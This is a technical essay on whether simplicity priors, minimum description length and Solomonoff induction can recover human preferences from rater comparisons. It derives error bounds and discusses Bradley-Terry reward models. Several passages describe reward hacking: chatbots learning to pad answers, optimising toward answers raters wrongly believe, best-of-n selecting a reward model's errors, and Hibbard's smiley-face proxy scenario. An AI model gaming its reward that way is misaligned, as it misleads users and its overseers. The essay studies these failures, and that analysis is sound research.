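# Whether simplicity priors and compression-based learning can recover human preferences from finite feedback

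## The question and the terms needed to ask it

In preference learning, a branch of machine learning, researchers try to infer what people want from the judgements they give. Its best-known use is in training chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a program learns to predict which they will favour, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers that the program scores highly. Nobody has to define a good answer, because the comparisons are supposed to convey it.

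A separate body of theory, older than chatbots, deals with learning from examples in general. Its theorems show that, under certain conditions, a learner that favours short explanations will, given enough examples, predict almost as well as the true rule would, even when that rule is complicated. Human preferences resemble a complicated rule and feedback resembles a supply of examples, so the theorems might apply to learning preferences from feedback. Whether they do depends on their conditions, which are easy to overlook, and on what it means to recover a preference.

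### From comparisons to a trained system

The raw material is the *comparison*: a prompt, two answers, and a *label* recording which answer the rater preferred. Raters are not perfectly consistent, so the learner needs some assumption about how preferences turn into labels. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*. Each answer has a score $r$, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference of the two scores:

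$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes none of them. Scores are therefore at best *identifiable* up to a constant. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it, apart from differences that have no consequences.

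The formula is the two-option case of Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose an option with probability proportional to $e^{\beta U}$, where $U$ is the option's expected utility and $\beta$ runs from zero (random choice) to infinity (always the best option). *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that people also err systematically, for instance through framing and anchoring, and that a model of random errors cannot represent this.

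A *reward model* is a learned function, nowadays a neural network, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Developers fit it by adjusting its weights to make the recorded labels as probable as possible under the formula. We can measure the misfit in bits. A label to which the model gave 95% probability adds about 0.07 bits, and one to which it gave 5% adds about 4.3.

In the optimisation step, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the chatbot towards high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. A variant that takes less compute draws many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods change the mix of answers. The reward model learned from pairs of answers that some earlier system wrote, but it now has to judge answers selected because it scores them highly. If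 it overrates some kind of answer, the chatbot will produce more of that kind.

### Three rules and one set of labels

Suppose raters compare answers to factual questions, and the designers want the chatbot to learn to prefer the correct answer. That is the *target*, the rule that the learner is meant to recover. In the first batch of data the correct answer always happens to be the longer one, and the raters happen to know the facts. Three rules then fit every label:

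1. Prefer the correct answer.
2. Prefer the longer answer.
3. Prefer the answer that the rater takes to be correct.

They differ on other comparisons. Contrary to what many people believe, glass is not a slow-flowing liquid, and flow does not explain why old window panes are thicker at the bottom.

| Comparison | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is correct and longer; the rater knows the facts | A | A | A | A |
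| A is correct and shorter; the rater knows the facts | A | B | A | A |
| A is correct and longer; the rater believes B (the glass myth) | A | A | B | B |

The first batch holds only comparisons like those in the top row, and a million more of them would not help choose between the rules. Rule 2 is what the literature calls a *shortcut*, a rule shorter than the target that agrees with it on the training data and differs elsewhere. Ruling it out requires a *separating comparison*, one on which two candidate rules give different answers, as in the middle row. A batch without such comparisons has poor *coverage*, which more varied data fix. Poor coverage means that the labelled data do not represent the cases and contrasts on which people will later use the learned preferences.

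The bottom row is also a separating comparison for rules 1 and 3, but its label counts against rule 1, the rule the designers want. Collecting more rows like it makes matters worse, because rule 3 predicts the labels better than rule 1 no matter how much data arrives.

### Description length and priors

To say that a learner "favours short explanations" one needs a way of measuring them. The *description length* of a rule is the number of bits needed to state it in some fixed language. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, starts from the idea that any regularity in data allows one to compress them. A string of 10,000 bits that repeats 0001 has a very short description (a one-line program prints it), while 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than the string itself. The *minimum description length* principle, MDL for short,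 then tells the learner to pick the hypothesis $H$ that minimises

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H),$$

the bits for the rule plus the bits for the data $D$ given the rule. For a rule that assigns probabilities, the second term is $-\log_2 P(D \mid H)$. That is the same quantity, up to the choice of units, that developers minimise when they fit a reward model. So ordinary reward modelling already contains the second half of MDL, and the first half enters only through whatever leaning towards simple functions the network and its training happen to have.

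Lengths in bits are also probabilities in disguise. Grünwald gives a code for three symbols: a is 0, b is 10 and c is 11. No codeword is the beginning of another, which makes it a *prefix code*, and one can read 01011 as "abc" without any commas. The codeword lengths are 1, 2 and 2, and

$$2^{-1} + 2^{-2} + 2^{-2} = 1.$$

The Kraft inequality is the fact that, for any prefix code, the sum of $2^{-\text{length}}$ over all codewords is at most 1. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves this by matching each codeword with the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion begins with it. In the example, 0 takes the lower half of the interval, 10 the third quarter and 11 the last quarter. A codeword of length $l$ takes up $2^{-l}$ of the interval. The pieces don't overlap, because no codeword begins another, so their sizes add up to at most 1. Conversely, given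 lengths that satisfy the inequality, one can cut the interval into pieces of the corresponding sizes, largest first, and read off a prefix code.

A rule of length $l$ can therefore receive prior weight $2^{-l}$, and the weights will sum to at most 1. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a description language as any assignment of lengths that meets the Kraft condition. Under this condition, at most $2^k$ rules have length $k$ or less. Because short rules are scarce, one that fits a lot of data is unlikely to do so by chance, and the MDL error bound depends on this scarcity.

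In an invented example of how the terms trade off, rule 2 takes 20 bits and rule 1 takes 30, so rule 2 starts with odds of $2^{10}$, about a thousand to one, in its favour. If labels are always correct, a single separating comparison eliminates rule 2. If raters err at random one time in ten, each such comparison moves the odds by a factor of nine towards whichever rule matches the label, and on average about four comparisons cancel rule 2's initial advantage.

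Suppose, however, that rule 3 takes 1,000 more bits to describe than rule 1, because it includes a description of what raters believe, and that false beliefs decide 5% of the labels. Under rule 1, those labels look like random slips, and encoding them takes about 0.29 bits per comparison. Rule 3 predicts them, so it needs no extra bits for them if there are no other slips. After roughly 3,500 comparisons, rule 3 gives the shorter total description of the rule and labels, and the gap keeps growing because its extra 1,000 bits are fixed while rule 1 needs more bits with every label.

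Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another, which could make choosing hypotheses by description length arbitrary. The universal prior, which weights every program by its length, relies on the fact that switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes description lengths by at most a constant. With a small sample, that constant may still determine which hypothesis is chosen.

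A learner without any such leaning cannot generalize to new comparisons. Suppose there are ten possible comparisons and seven are labelled. Of the 1,024 ways to label all ten, eight agree with the seven known labels, and for each remaining comparison, four of the eight favour A and four favour B. A learner that treats all eight alike therefore has no basis for predicting the remaining labels. Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories* (2008), makes the same count for black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels. There are $2^{65536}$ such images and $2^{2^{65536}}$ ways to divide them into positive and negative, so a learner without a bias would need to see every image. The count proves that a learner needs some prior, but it doesn't show whether the priors of actual learners are good or bad, though people sometimes use it as if it did.

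### What "recover" can mean

Much disagreement about this topic comes from people using one word for three achievements.

In the weakest sense, a learner recovers preferences if it predicts labels on new examples from the *training distribution*, the distribution the labelled examples came from. The MDL theorems apply directly to this sense. Rule 2 also succeeds in this sense as long as correct answers remain the longer ones.

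A developer who plans to optimise a chatbot needs the second sense, in which the reward model must correctly rank the answers the chatbot will choose among once optimised. Rule 2 fails badly at this because a chatbot trained against it learns to pad its answers. Rule 3 ranks answers correctly where raters have the facts right. Where they don't, it rewards answers that sound right to them, and optimisation will push the chatbot towards those answers.

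The third sense is finding the preferences behind the labels. In the glass comparison, the rater wants a correct answer but has a false belief about glass. A learner that recovered the preference would learn that the rater wants a correct answer without adopting the false belief. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an AI Alignment Forum essay, describes the goal as a utility function that captures what humans care about, so that a system optimising it could do better by people than they could do themselves, whereas imitation could at best match them. The essay grants the learner unlimited computing power and data, including records of what people would do in simulated worlds with false memories, which removes the problem of distribution shift. Recovering the preferences behind the labels is still hard under these assumptions. Tan and colleagues cite a result that even a bias towards simpler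 models of human decision-making fails to single out the right preferences.

A problem is *realizable* if the true data-generating rule is among the learner's hypotheses, and *misspecified* otherwise. Here rule 3 generates the labels, so a learner whose hypotheses include rule 3 is in the favourable, realizable case. By the theorems, it will settle on rule 3 given enough varied data, even though the designers wanted rule 1.

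### Hibbard's proposal and the replies to it

The argument is older than the current technology. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, thought that laws for robots would always be ambiguous and proposed giving machines values learned from examples. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines to reinforce their behaviour. The modern pipeline has broadly the same two steps, training a scorer and then optimising a system against it. Hibbard already saw the danger that a machine that maximised average happiness might be rewarded when unhappy people died.

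Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asked whether such a machine might group a tiny smiley-face picture with smiling people and fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, found this contradictory because it assumes a machine clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one. By then, he had also moved beyond the hard-wired version of the idea.

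Yudkowsky answers that objection in *Magical Categories*. Telling two images apart is trivial, he argues, because it only requires comparing pixels, but deciding which of them belongs with the positive examples is a different problem. If the training data contain three smiles marked positive and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car marked negative, then a concept that includes molecular smileys and a concept that excludes them both fit the data. The learner's inductive bias determines which concept it adopts, and that concept is right only if it matches what the person wanted.

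He illustrates the point with a story that he admits may not be true. Researchers train a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it then classifies 100 held-out photographs perfectly. In the army's own tests it does no better than chance, because the researchers had photographed all the tanks on cloudy days. The network succeeds in the first sense of recovery but fails in the second. The essay ends with a problem closer to rule 3, which is that a machine with a flawless concept of "smile" would still optimise smiles, when Hibbard had wanted it to optimise happiness.

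Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, expressed the opposing hope in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay. He argued that intelligence requires forming reliable deep abstractions, so a superintelligent machine would not confuse smiling faces with happy people by accident. *Are magical categories relatively simple?* (2012) turned this into a proposal about compression. "Happy person" is a long concept to specify from nothing, but a learner that compresses its categories together with a vast collection of photographs, texts and historical records will need the concept of a person anyway to compress the records. Using that concept in a category then adds little length. The relevant measure is $K(x \mid y) = K(x + y) - K(y)$, the extra length needed to describe the category $x$ once the data $y$ has been described. Language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human text, have made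 this proposal much less speculative than it was in 2012, since they can easily explain why a molecular smiley is not a happy person.

*Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012) discusses the same hope. Hibbard argued that an accurate model of the world includes a model of human values, since humans are part of the world, and that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn them. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed but replied that capability does not imply motivation. The three rules suggest a more specific worry. A learner that has compressed enough human text will have a concept of a correct answer that takes few bits to specify, which helps against rule 2. But it will also have an equally usable concept of what people *believe* to be correct, and where the two concepts disagree, the labels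 fit the second better.

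## Guarantees from description length and the conditions they set

Perfect labels are the easiest case. Suppose that the target takes $k$ bits to describe and labels every comparison without error. The learner sees $n$ independent labelled comparisons and returns the shortest rule that agrees with all of them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, that rule satisfies

$$\text{error} \le \frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n},$$

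where the error is the chance that the rule and the target disagree on a new comparison from the training distribution. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth introduced this kind of argument in *Occam's Razor* (1987). The version here is the one that Yang and colleagues state and prove in their paper on recursive language models.

### Proof of the bound

A rule that disagrees with the target on a fraction $p$ of comparisons matches it on $n$ independent random comparisons with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. So a rule that is wrong 1% of the time has about one chance in 23,000 of fitting all 1,000 comparisons in a sample of that size.

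There are infinitely many wrong rules, however, and one of them might fit by luck. The proof handles this by giving each rule $h$, of length $|h|$, its own error threshold:

$$\epsilon_h = \frac{|h| \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

If the error of $h$ exceeds $\epsilon_h$, the chance that $h$ fits all the data is at most $e^{-n\epsilon_h} = \delta\, 2^{-|h|}$. The chance that some rule with error above its threshold fits the data is at most the sum of these chances. By the Kraft inequality, the sum of $2^{-|h|}$ over all rules is at most 1, so the total is at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule $h$ that fits the data therefore has error at most $\epsilon_h$. The target fits the data and has $k$ bits, so the shortest fitting rule has at most $k$ bits, and the bound follows.

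Any rule that fits the data has a guarantee based on its own length, so the learner doesn't have to find the shortest one. Nobody knows how to find the shortest rule efficiently when the language is rich.

Using a broad language also requires relatively few extra comparisons. Yang and colleagues point out that making the class of rules a million times larger adds only about 20 bits to the length of each rule, or about 1,400 comparisons at 1% error. Designers therefore don't need to know in advance what form human preferences take, as long as their language can describe those preferences briefly. This holds only on the training distribution. Yang and colleagues also prove that outside it, the shortest rule can fail where a longer one would have worked.

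### What the bound requires in numbers

At 1% error and 99% confidence, a 1,000-bit target needs about 70,000 comparisons and a million-bit target about 69 million. With 160,000 comparisons, the same guarantee covers targets of up to about 2,300 bits.

How much 2,300 bits can describe depends on the language. At eight bits per character, they encode about 290 characters, which is two or three sentences. If the code is a good language model, English takes roughly one bit per character, and 2,300 bits encode a page of instructions. *Are magical categories relatively simple?* expresses a similar hope, that a learner that already has human concepts can describe human preferences briefly. The proof permits such a language, provided that designers fix it before they see the labels. A later section takes up the empirical question of how long the rules behind real feedback are.

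The bound is too weak to be useful for a neural network stored weight by weight. A reward model with four billion weights at 16 bits each takes 64 billion bits, so the bound would require 4.4 trillion comparisons to guarantee 1% error. Even guaranteeing an error below 50%, the rate of a coin toss, would require about 89 billion comparisons.

These numbers are sufficient, but a learner may well need fewer. A developer who only wants a finished reward model's error rate can measure it to within about 1.5 percentage points on 10,000 held-out comparisons, however long the rule is. The theorem is useful for explaining in advance why learning should succeed and what its success depends on.

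### Labels with mistakes

When raters make mistakes, usually no short rule fits all the labels, so a learner that fits every label has to memorise the mistakes. Manoj and Srebro (2023), in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, analysed how much this reduces accuracy on new examples when raters err independently with a fixed probability $\eta$.

The shortest program that fits everything does not contain a list of the mislabelled comparisons, because naming them would take too many bits. It is cheaper to combine the target with a scrambling function that reverses a share $\eta$ of all answers in an apparently random way. About one in $2^{nH(\eta)}$ such functions reverses exactly the mislabelled training examples, where

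$$H(\eta) = -\eta \log_2 \eta - (1-\eta)\log_2(1-\eta).$$

Picking out that function therefore takes about $nH(\eta)$ bits, or 0.47 bits per label if raters err 10% of the time ($\eta = 0.1$). On new comparisons, the function still reverses 10% of the target's answers, no matter how much data the learner gets. The learner then disagrees with $2\eta(1-\eta)$, or 18%, of fresh labels from the same raters, whereas the target would disagree with only 10%.

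Researchers call this *tempered* overfitting because the result is worse than the best achievable but much better than guessing. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves a related result for the smallest neural network that fits noisy labels. In its construction, some weights copy a network that computes the target, others memorise the wrong labels, and two further layers combine the outputs.

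MDL uses a *two-part code*, which describes the rule and then the labels, so it can allow for slips. But if 10% of the $n$ labels are random slips, the target takes $k$ bits and the slips take about $0.47n$ more, while the memorising program takes about $k + 0.47n$ bits and the labels then take none. The totals are almost equal, so plain MDL hardly distinguishes between the two. If the learner counts each bit of the rule twice, the memorising program's total is about $0.47n$ bits longer than the target's.

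With this double weight, a proof much like the earlier one goes through. Let each rule $q$ assign a probability $q(D)$ to the observed labels $D$, and let $p$ be the rule that really generates them. For one random comparison, define

$$\rho_q = \text{average over comparisons of } \sum_{y} \sqrt{p(y)\,q(y)},$$

where $y$ runs over the two possible labels. This number is 1 if $q$ and $p$ always give the same probabilities and smaller otherwise. The expected value of $\sqrt{q(D)/p(D)}$ is $\rho_q^{\,n}$, which takes the place of $(1-p)^n$ in the earlier proof. Now divide each $\sqrt{q(D)/p(D)}$ by $\rho_q^{\,n}$, multiply by $2^{-|q|}$ and add up over all rules. By the Kraft inequality, the expected total is at most 1, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ no single term exceeds $1/\delta$. Taking logarithms gives, for every rule at once,

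$$n \ln\frac{1}{\rho_q} \le |q|\ln 2 + \tfrac12 \ln\frac{p(D)}{q(D)} + \ln\frac1\delta.$$

A learner that minimises $2|q|\ln 2 + \ln(1/q(D))$ makes the first two terms on the right at most $k \ln 2$, the value they have for the true rule. Suppose that raters err at a known rate $\eta$ and that the learned rule disagrees with the target on a fraction $d$ of comparisons. Then $\rho = 1 - d\,(1 - 2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)})$, and

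$$d \le \frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n\,\left(1 - 2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}\right)}.$$

Without slips, this is the original bound. A 10% slip rate multiplies the required data by 2.5, and a 25% rate by about 7.5. Random noise therefore increases the required data by a constant factor, because each separating comparison still favours the target on average.

Mistakes with an unknown pattern are much more expensive, since they may fall on exactly the comparisons that separate the target from its rivals. The learner then has to compare overall error rates. A measured error rate fluctuates by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, so telling 10% from 11% takes tens of thousands of examples even for one rule. The general guarantee, which Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, use under the name of the Occam's Razor bound, is

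$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The table gives the consequences at 99% confidence. In the first three rows, the learned rule disagrees with the target on at most 1% of comparisons. In the last row, the rule's true error is at most one percentage point above its training error.

| Mistakes in the labels | Comparisons for 1,000 bits | Comparisons for a million bits | Length that 160,000 comparisons certify |
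|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70,000 | 69 million | 2,300 bits |
| Random, 10% | 174,000 | 173 million | 920 bits |
| Random, 25% | 520,000 | 517 million | 300 bits |
| Any pattern | 3.5 million | 3.5 billion | 40 bits |

Manoj and Srebro also quote a bound that lies between these cases. If the best rule has error $L$, a learner that correctly balances training error and description length has error at most $L$ plus a constant times $k/n + \sqrt{L\,k/n}$. When $L$ is small, the square-root term adds little, and the learner needs about as much data as it would with perfect labels.

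### Targets that no finite description fits exactly

So far the true rule has had a finite length. A score in the Bradley–Terry model is a real number, and most real numbers have no finite description. Barron and Cover dealt with this in *Minimum Complexity Density Estimation* (1991) by letting short rules approximate the true one. Their *index of resolvability* is

$$R_n(p) = \min_q \left[ \frac{|q|}{n} + D(p\,\|\,q) \right],$$

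where $D(p\,\|\,q)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits per label that one pays for encoding labels from $p$ with a code designed for $q$. The index is the best compromise between the length of an approximation and its inaccuracy. Barron and Cover showed that it limits how far an MDL learner's predictions can be from the truth.

A rule might contain one unknown number, such as the size of a rater's bonus for politeness. Each additional binary digit of that number adds one bit to the description and roughly quarters the divergence. With $n$ comparisons, the best precision is about $\tfrac12 \log_2 n$ digits, which is between eight and nine for 160,000 comparisons. Further digits would add more bits than they save. A reward rule with 100 such numbers therefore takes about 860 bits, and the learner does not need their exact values.

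For any fixed approximation, the description length divided by $n$ tends to zero as $n$ grows, so the index tends to zero whenever describable rules come arbitrarily close to the truth. Otherwise, the divergence stays above some positive amount, and so does the error bound.

### Bounds for large networks

Counting every weight at full precision gives useless bounds for neural networks, so researchers look for better measures of how much information a network has taken from its data.

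*PAC-Bayes* bounds replace the single learned rule with a probability distribution $Q$ over rules, such as the trained weights with random noise added. The designer fixes another distribution $P$, the prior, before seeing the data. The bound then uses the KL divergence $D(Q\,\|\,P)$, measured in natural-logarithm units, in place of $k \ln 2$. The two are equal when $Q$ is concentrated on a single rule with prior probability $2^{-k}$. Using a distribution helps when many similar weight settings work equally well. If a weight can lie anywhere in a sixteenth of its prior range without harming predictions, specifying it takes 4 bits, even if the computer stores it in 16.

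Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VRM*, apply such a bound to a reward model. Their network first infers hidden variables, namely the weight that each objective (such as safety or helpfulness) deserves for the prompt and some semantic features of each answer. It then computes the score from these variables. With $n$ comparisons, the bound on the chance of misordering a new pair is

$$\text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{D + \ln(1/\delta) + \tfrac52 \ln n + 8}{2n-1}}.$$

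Here $D$ is the divergence between the inferred distributions of the hidden variables and their priors, summed over all training comparisons. This sum grows with $n$, so the penalty approaches a constant if the average divergence per comparison does. The bound therefore does not support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that enough data will make the penalty small. An average of 0.72 bits per comparison already adds 50 percentage points. The divergence cannot be zero, because the score depends on the answers only through the hidden variables, which would carry no information about the answers if they always followed their priors. The bound also has no penalty for the weights of the networks that infer the variables, although training fits those weights to the same labels.

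The paper gives no numerical value for the bound, but its experimental evidence is better. On a cleaned preference dataset, accuracy rose from 89.0% with an ordinary reward model to 92.4%. However, GPT-4 labelled the training data, so the experiment measures how well a network predicts GPT-4's judgements.

Another approach, the *prequential code*, avoids describing the weights. A sender and a receiver share the learning procedure and the unlabelled examples. The sender encodes each label using the predictions of a model trained on the labels already sent, and the receiver trains the same model to decode it. Suppose that a rater always picks A and that, after $t$ labels, the shared model gives A a probability of $(t+1)/(t+2)$. The successive probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and their product after $n$ labels is $1/(n+1)$. A thousand labels therefore take about 10 bits. If both had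 known from the start that the rater always picks A, they would have needed none. The difference, called the *regret*, is the number of extra bits used because the model had to learn the rule.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, use the same quantity for neural networks. They send the labels in 40 blocks of increasing size and retrain the network after each block. The regret is the total code length minus the code length under the final network. The receiver ends up with the same trained network as the sender without having received any weights, which suggests that the regret contains a description of the network. The paper proves a version of this. Under a certain condition, the expected regret is at least the description length of the trained weights, measured against the distribution of weights that the same training procedure would produce if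 the labels varied.

Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance, whether measured by loss or error rate. A rival measure based on the information in the weights had correlations of 0.25 for loss and 0.08 for error rate. The regret's correlations were similarly strong for 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

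The correlations are less surprising than they may look. Each intermediate network encodes images that it hasn't yet trained on, so the regret already contains something like a test score, though one that needs no data beyond the training set. It is still a useful measurement. It doesn't amount to a guarantee, for three reasons:

- Nobody can check the condition directly. The trained network must give the actual labels at least the probability that they have among all label sets that would have led to the same weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues argue that this is typical of networks that fit their data well, and that it fails both for underfitting and for strong memorisation. Three badly underfitted CIFAR-100 networks had a negative regret, which can't bound any length.
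- The bound covers a fixed test set drawn together with the training set, and extending it to future examples is an open problem.
- The bound for deterministic training pays for naming which examples went into the test set, and this alone makes it empty. It excludes a number of test errors only if a random split would produce that many with a probability below the rule's prior weight times $\delta$. Naming the split divides the prior weight by the number of possible splits. Even the most extreme outcome, in which the rule gets every test example wrong, has at least one chance in that number. The bound therefore never excludes a test error of 100%.

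For large reward models, theory offers an explanation of why compression and generalisation go together, and a measure that tracks generalisation well on images. Neither paper gives a guaranteed error rate for a real reward model.

### When no hypothesis is right

The proof for noisy labels assumed that the process generating the labels was on the learner's list. Grünwald and Langford showed that when it isn't, the learner may not settle on the best rule available, even with unlimited data.

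In the example, each comparison is easy or hard. There is one good rule and infinitely many bad ones, and each rule uses a separate feature of the comparison. Every bad rule is always right on easy comparisons and right half the time on hard ones, independently of the others. Let 70% of comparisons be hard, so that each bad rule errs 35% of the time, and let the good rule err 20% of the time.

A given bad rule gets all $0.7n$ hard comparisons right with probability $2^{-0.7n}$, so probably about one of the first $2^{0.7n}$ bad rules fits the whole sample by luck. Naming that rule takes about $0.7n$ bits if prior weight falls off slowly along the list, as it does in some widely used priors. The good rule takes almost no bits to name, but encoding its errors takes $H(0.2)\,n \approx 0.72n$ bits. The lucky rule therefore has the shorter total description, so MDL picks it, and it errs on 35%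 of new comparisons. More data will rule out this particular rule, but by then another bad rule further down the list will fit the larger sample by luck.

By this argument, the excess error can come arbitrarily close to 16 percentage points. A prior that falls off faster reduces the excess error but does not eliminate it. Grünwald and Langford proved that Bayesian learners that average over rules can fail in the same way.

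The learner fails because its noise model assumes that a rule's errors are equally likely on all comparisons, whereas here they depend on difficulty. In a variant of the example, the learner still misses the good rule, even though that rule errs only on hard comparisons and is the best possible predictor. People presumably also make more mistakes on hard comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model allows for more errors when scores are close, so it avoids this mistake, but it can be wrong in other ways, which are covered in the section on its statistical theory.

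In *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, Zhu and Srebro (2025) found that if the best rule errs at rate $L$, the highest error rate plain MDL can end up with is exactly $1 - 2^{-H(L)}$, or 39% for $L = 20\%$. This can happen even when the best rule has a prior weight of 10%, which corresponds to a description of about 3.3 bits, so the high error does not come from the best rule being long.

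They also determined how heavily the learner should weight the rule's length. Any fixed weight leaves a gap in the worst case. A weight that grows with the number of comparisons $n$, but more slowly than $n/\log n$, closes this gap, and one proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ gives the best rate. For a 1,000-bit target and 160,000 comparisons, their formula gives a weight of about 13, compared with 1 in plain MDL and 2 in the proof for random slips. If the weight exceeds about ten times $n$, the learner can do as badly as a coin toss.

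Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, observed the failure in ordinary linear regression. Their model assumed constant noise, but the noise in the data varied. As the sample grew, the Bayesian learner favoured increasingly complicated models. Their remedy, SafeBayes, raises the probability of the data to a power below 1, the *learning rate*, before combining it with the prior. Halving the learning rate has the same effect on the choice of rule as doubling the weight on the rule's length. SafeBayes chooses the rate by how well the resulting learner predicts each next observation in the data. Grünwald and van Ommen report encouraging results on their examples.

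This failure is probably the least worrying one for reward models. The example depends on an unlimited supply of unrelated rules, and Grünwald and Langford note that sufficiently simple model classes are safe. Developers can also tune regularisation on held-out comparisons, which serves much the same purpose as tuning the learning rate. All these remedies lead to the rule that best predicts labels on the training distribution, even if the designers wanted a different one.

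### The conditions

Someone who wants to apply these guarantees to human feedback needs five things to be true.

1. *The examples are independent.* The step from $1-p$ to $(1-p)^n$ depends on this. A rater who ranks four answers to one prompt produces six comparisons, but they share a rater, a prompt and the answers. If 160,000 comparisons arise in this way, there are only about 27,000 independent prompts, and with perfect labels the length they certify drops from 2,300 bits to about 380.

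2. *The comparisons at use come from the training distribution.* The bound limits how often the rule errs, and it allows the errors to fall anywhere. Suppose that a reward model is right about 99% of answers and gives the remaining 1% the highest scores of all. A system that draws 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score will pick one of the bad answers 63% of the time.

3. *The target is short enough for the amount of data.* The relevant length is the one in the learner's own language, which designers have to fix before they see the labels. For a neural network, the language is whatever leaning its architecture, earlier training and optimiser produce, and nobody can read lengths off it directly.

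4. *The noise model is correct, or the learner guards against its being wrong.* Random slips at a constant rate multiply the data requirement by a moderate factor. Mistakes with an unknown pattern raise it far more, and plain MDL may then never reach the best rule.

5. *The labels express the target.* In every one of these theorems, the target is by definition the rule that generates the labels, apart from noise. In the opening example that is rule 3.

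## Guarantees from the universal prior

The MDL guarantees require independent comparisons and a correct model of the raters' slips. A predictor that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 requires neither and assumes only that some computer program, possibly a randomized one, generates the labels. However, nobody can run the predictor exactly, and its guarantee contains a constant that can be larger than the number of labels in any set of feedback.

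### The prior and the predictor

Where MDL picks one rule, Solomonoff's predictor averages over all of them, including rules that give probabilities. Each program $\nu$ reads the comparisons one at a time and gives a probability for the next label, based on everything so far. As in MDL, a program of length $|\nu|$ gets weight $2^{-|\nu|}$ and the programs form a prefix code, so each must mark its own end. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives a simple way to do this: write as many zeros as the string has bits, then a 1, then the string, so that a five-bit string becomes eleven bits long.

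The probability of the labels $D$ under this *universal prior* is

$$M(D) = \sum_\nu 2^{-|\nu|}\, \nu(D),$$

and the forecast that the next label is A is $M(D\text{A})/M(D)$. Programs that gave high probability to the past labels have the most influence on the forecast.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) presents the prior as a compromise between two old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, and William of Ockham is remembered for preferring the simplest. The universal prior gives every program some weight, which halves with each extra bit of length. The paper also derives the same prior by supposing that a general-purpose computer runs a program written by coin tosses. The prior probability of the data is then the chance that the computer's output begins with that data. A particular 20-bit program comes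 up about once in a million attempts, and a longer one comes up less often, even though every toss is fair.

### Solomonoff's theorem

Suppose that the true source of the labels, $\mu$, is a program of $k$ bits. It is one of the terms in the sum, so for any labels $D$ whatsoever

$$M(D) \ge 2^{-k} \mu(D).$$

This property is called *dominance*. Taking logarithms, it implies that encoding the labels with $M$ takes at most $k$ bits more than encoding them with the true source. If the labels contain no randomness, then $\mu(D) = 1$ and the encoding takes at most $k$ bits in total. Each time the label that $M$ makes more likely turns out to be wrong, the actual label had probability at most 1/2 and so took at least one bit to encode. Always predicting the more likely label therefore leads to at most $k$ mistakes. For a 1,000-bit rule, that means at most 1,000 mistakes, however many comparisons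 follow.

With random labels one has to compare probabilities. Let $p_t$ be the true chance that label $t$ is A, given everything before it, and $q_t$ the chance according to $M$. The expected value of $\ln(\mu(D)/M(D))$ is the sum, over all steps, of the expected KL divergence between the two forecasts. Dominance limits this sum to $k \ln 2$. For two possible labels, the divergence is at least $2(p_t - q_t)^2$, a standard fact known as Pinsker's inequality. Therefore

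$$\text{expected value of } \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (p_t - q_t)^2 \le \frac{k \ln 2}{2}.$$

Rathmanner and Hutter add up the squared errors for both possible next symbols, which doubles the left side. The total is then less than $K(\mu)\ln 2 + O(1)$, where $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the source and $O(1)$ is a constant that does not depend on the source. Each bit of program length therefore adds about 0.69 to the bound.

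For a 1,000-bit source, the sum of $(p_t - q_t)^2$ is at most 347. This limits the typical (root-mean-square) error to 4.7 percentage points over 160,000 comparisons and 1.9 points over a million. For a million-bit source, the limit on the sum is about 347,000. Each comparison adds at most 1 to the sum, so 160,000 comparisons can't reach that limit, and the theorem doesn't constrain the error at all.

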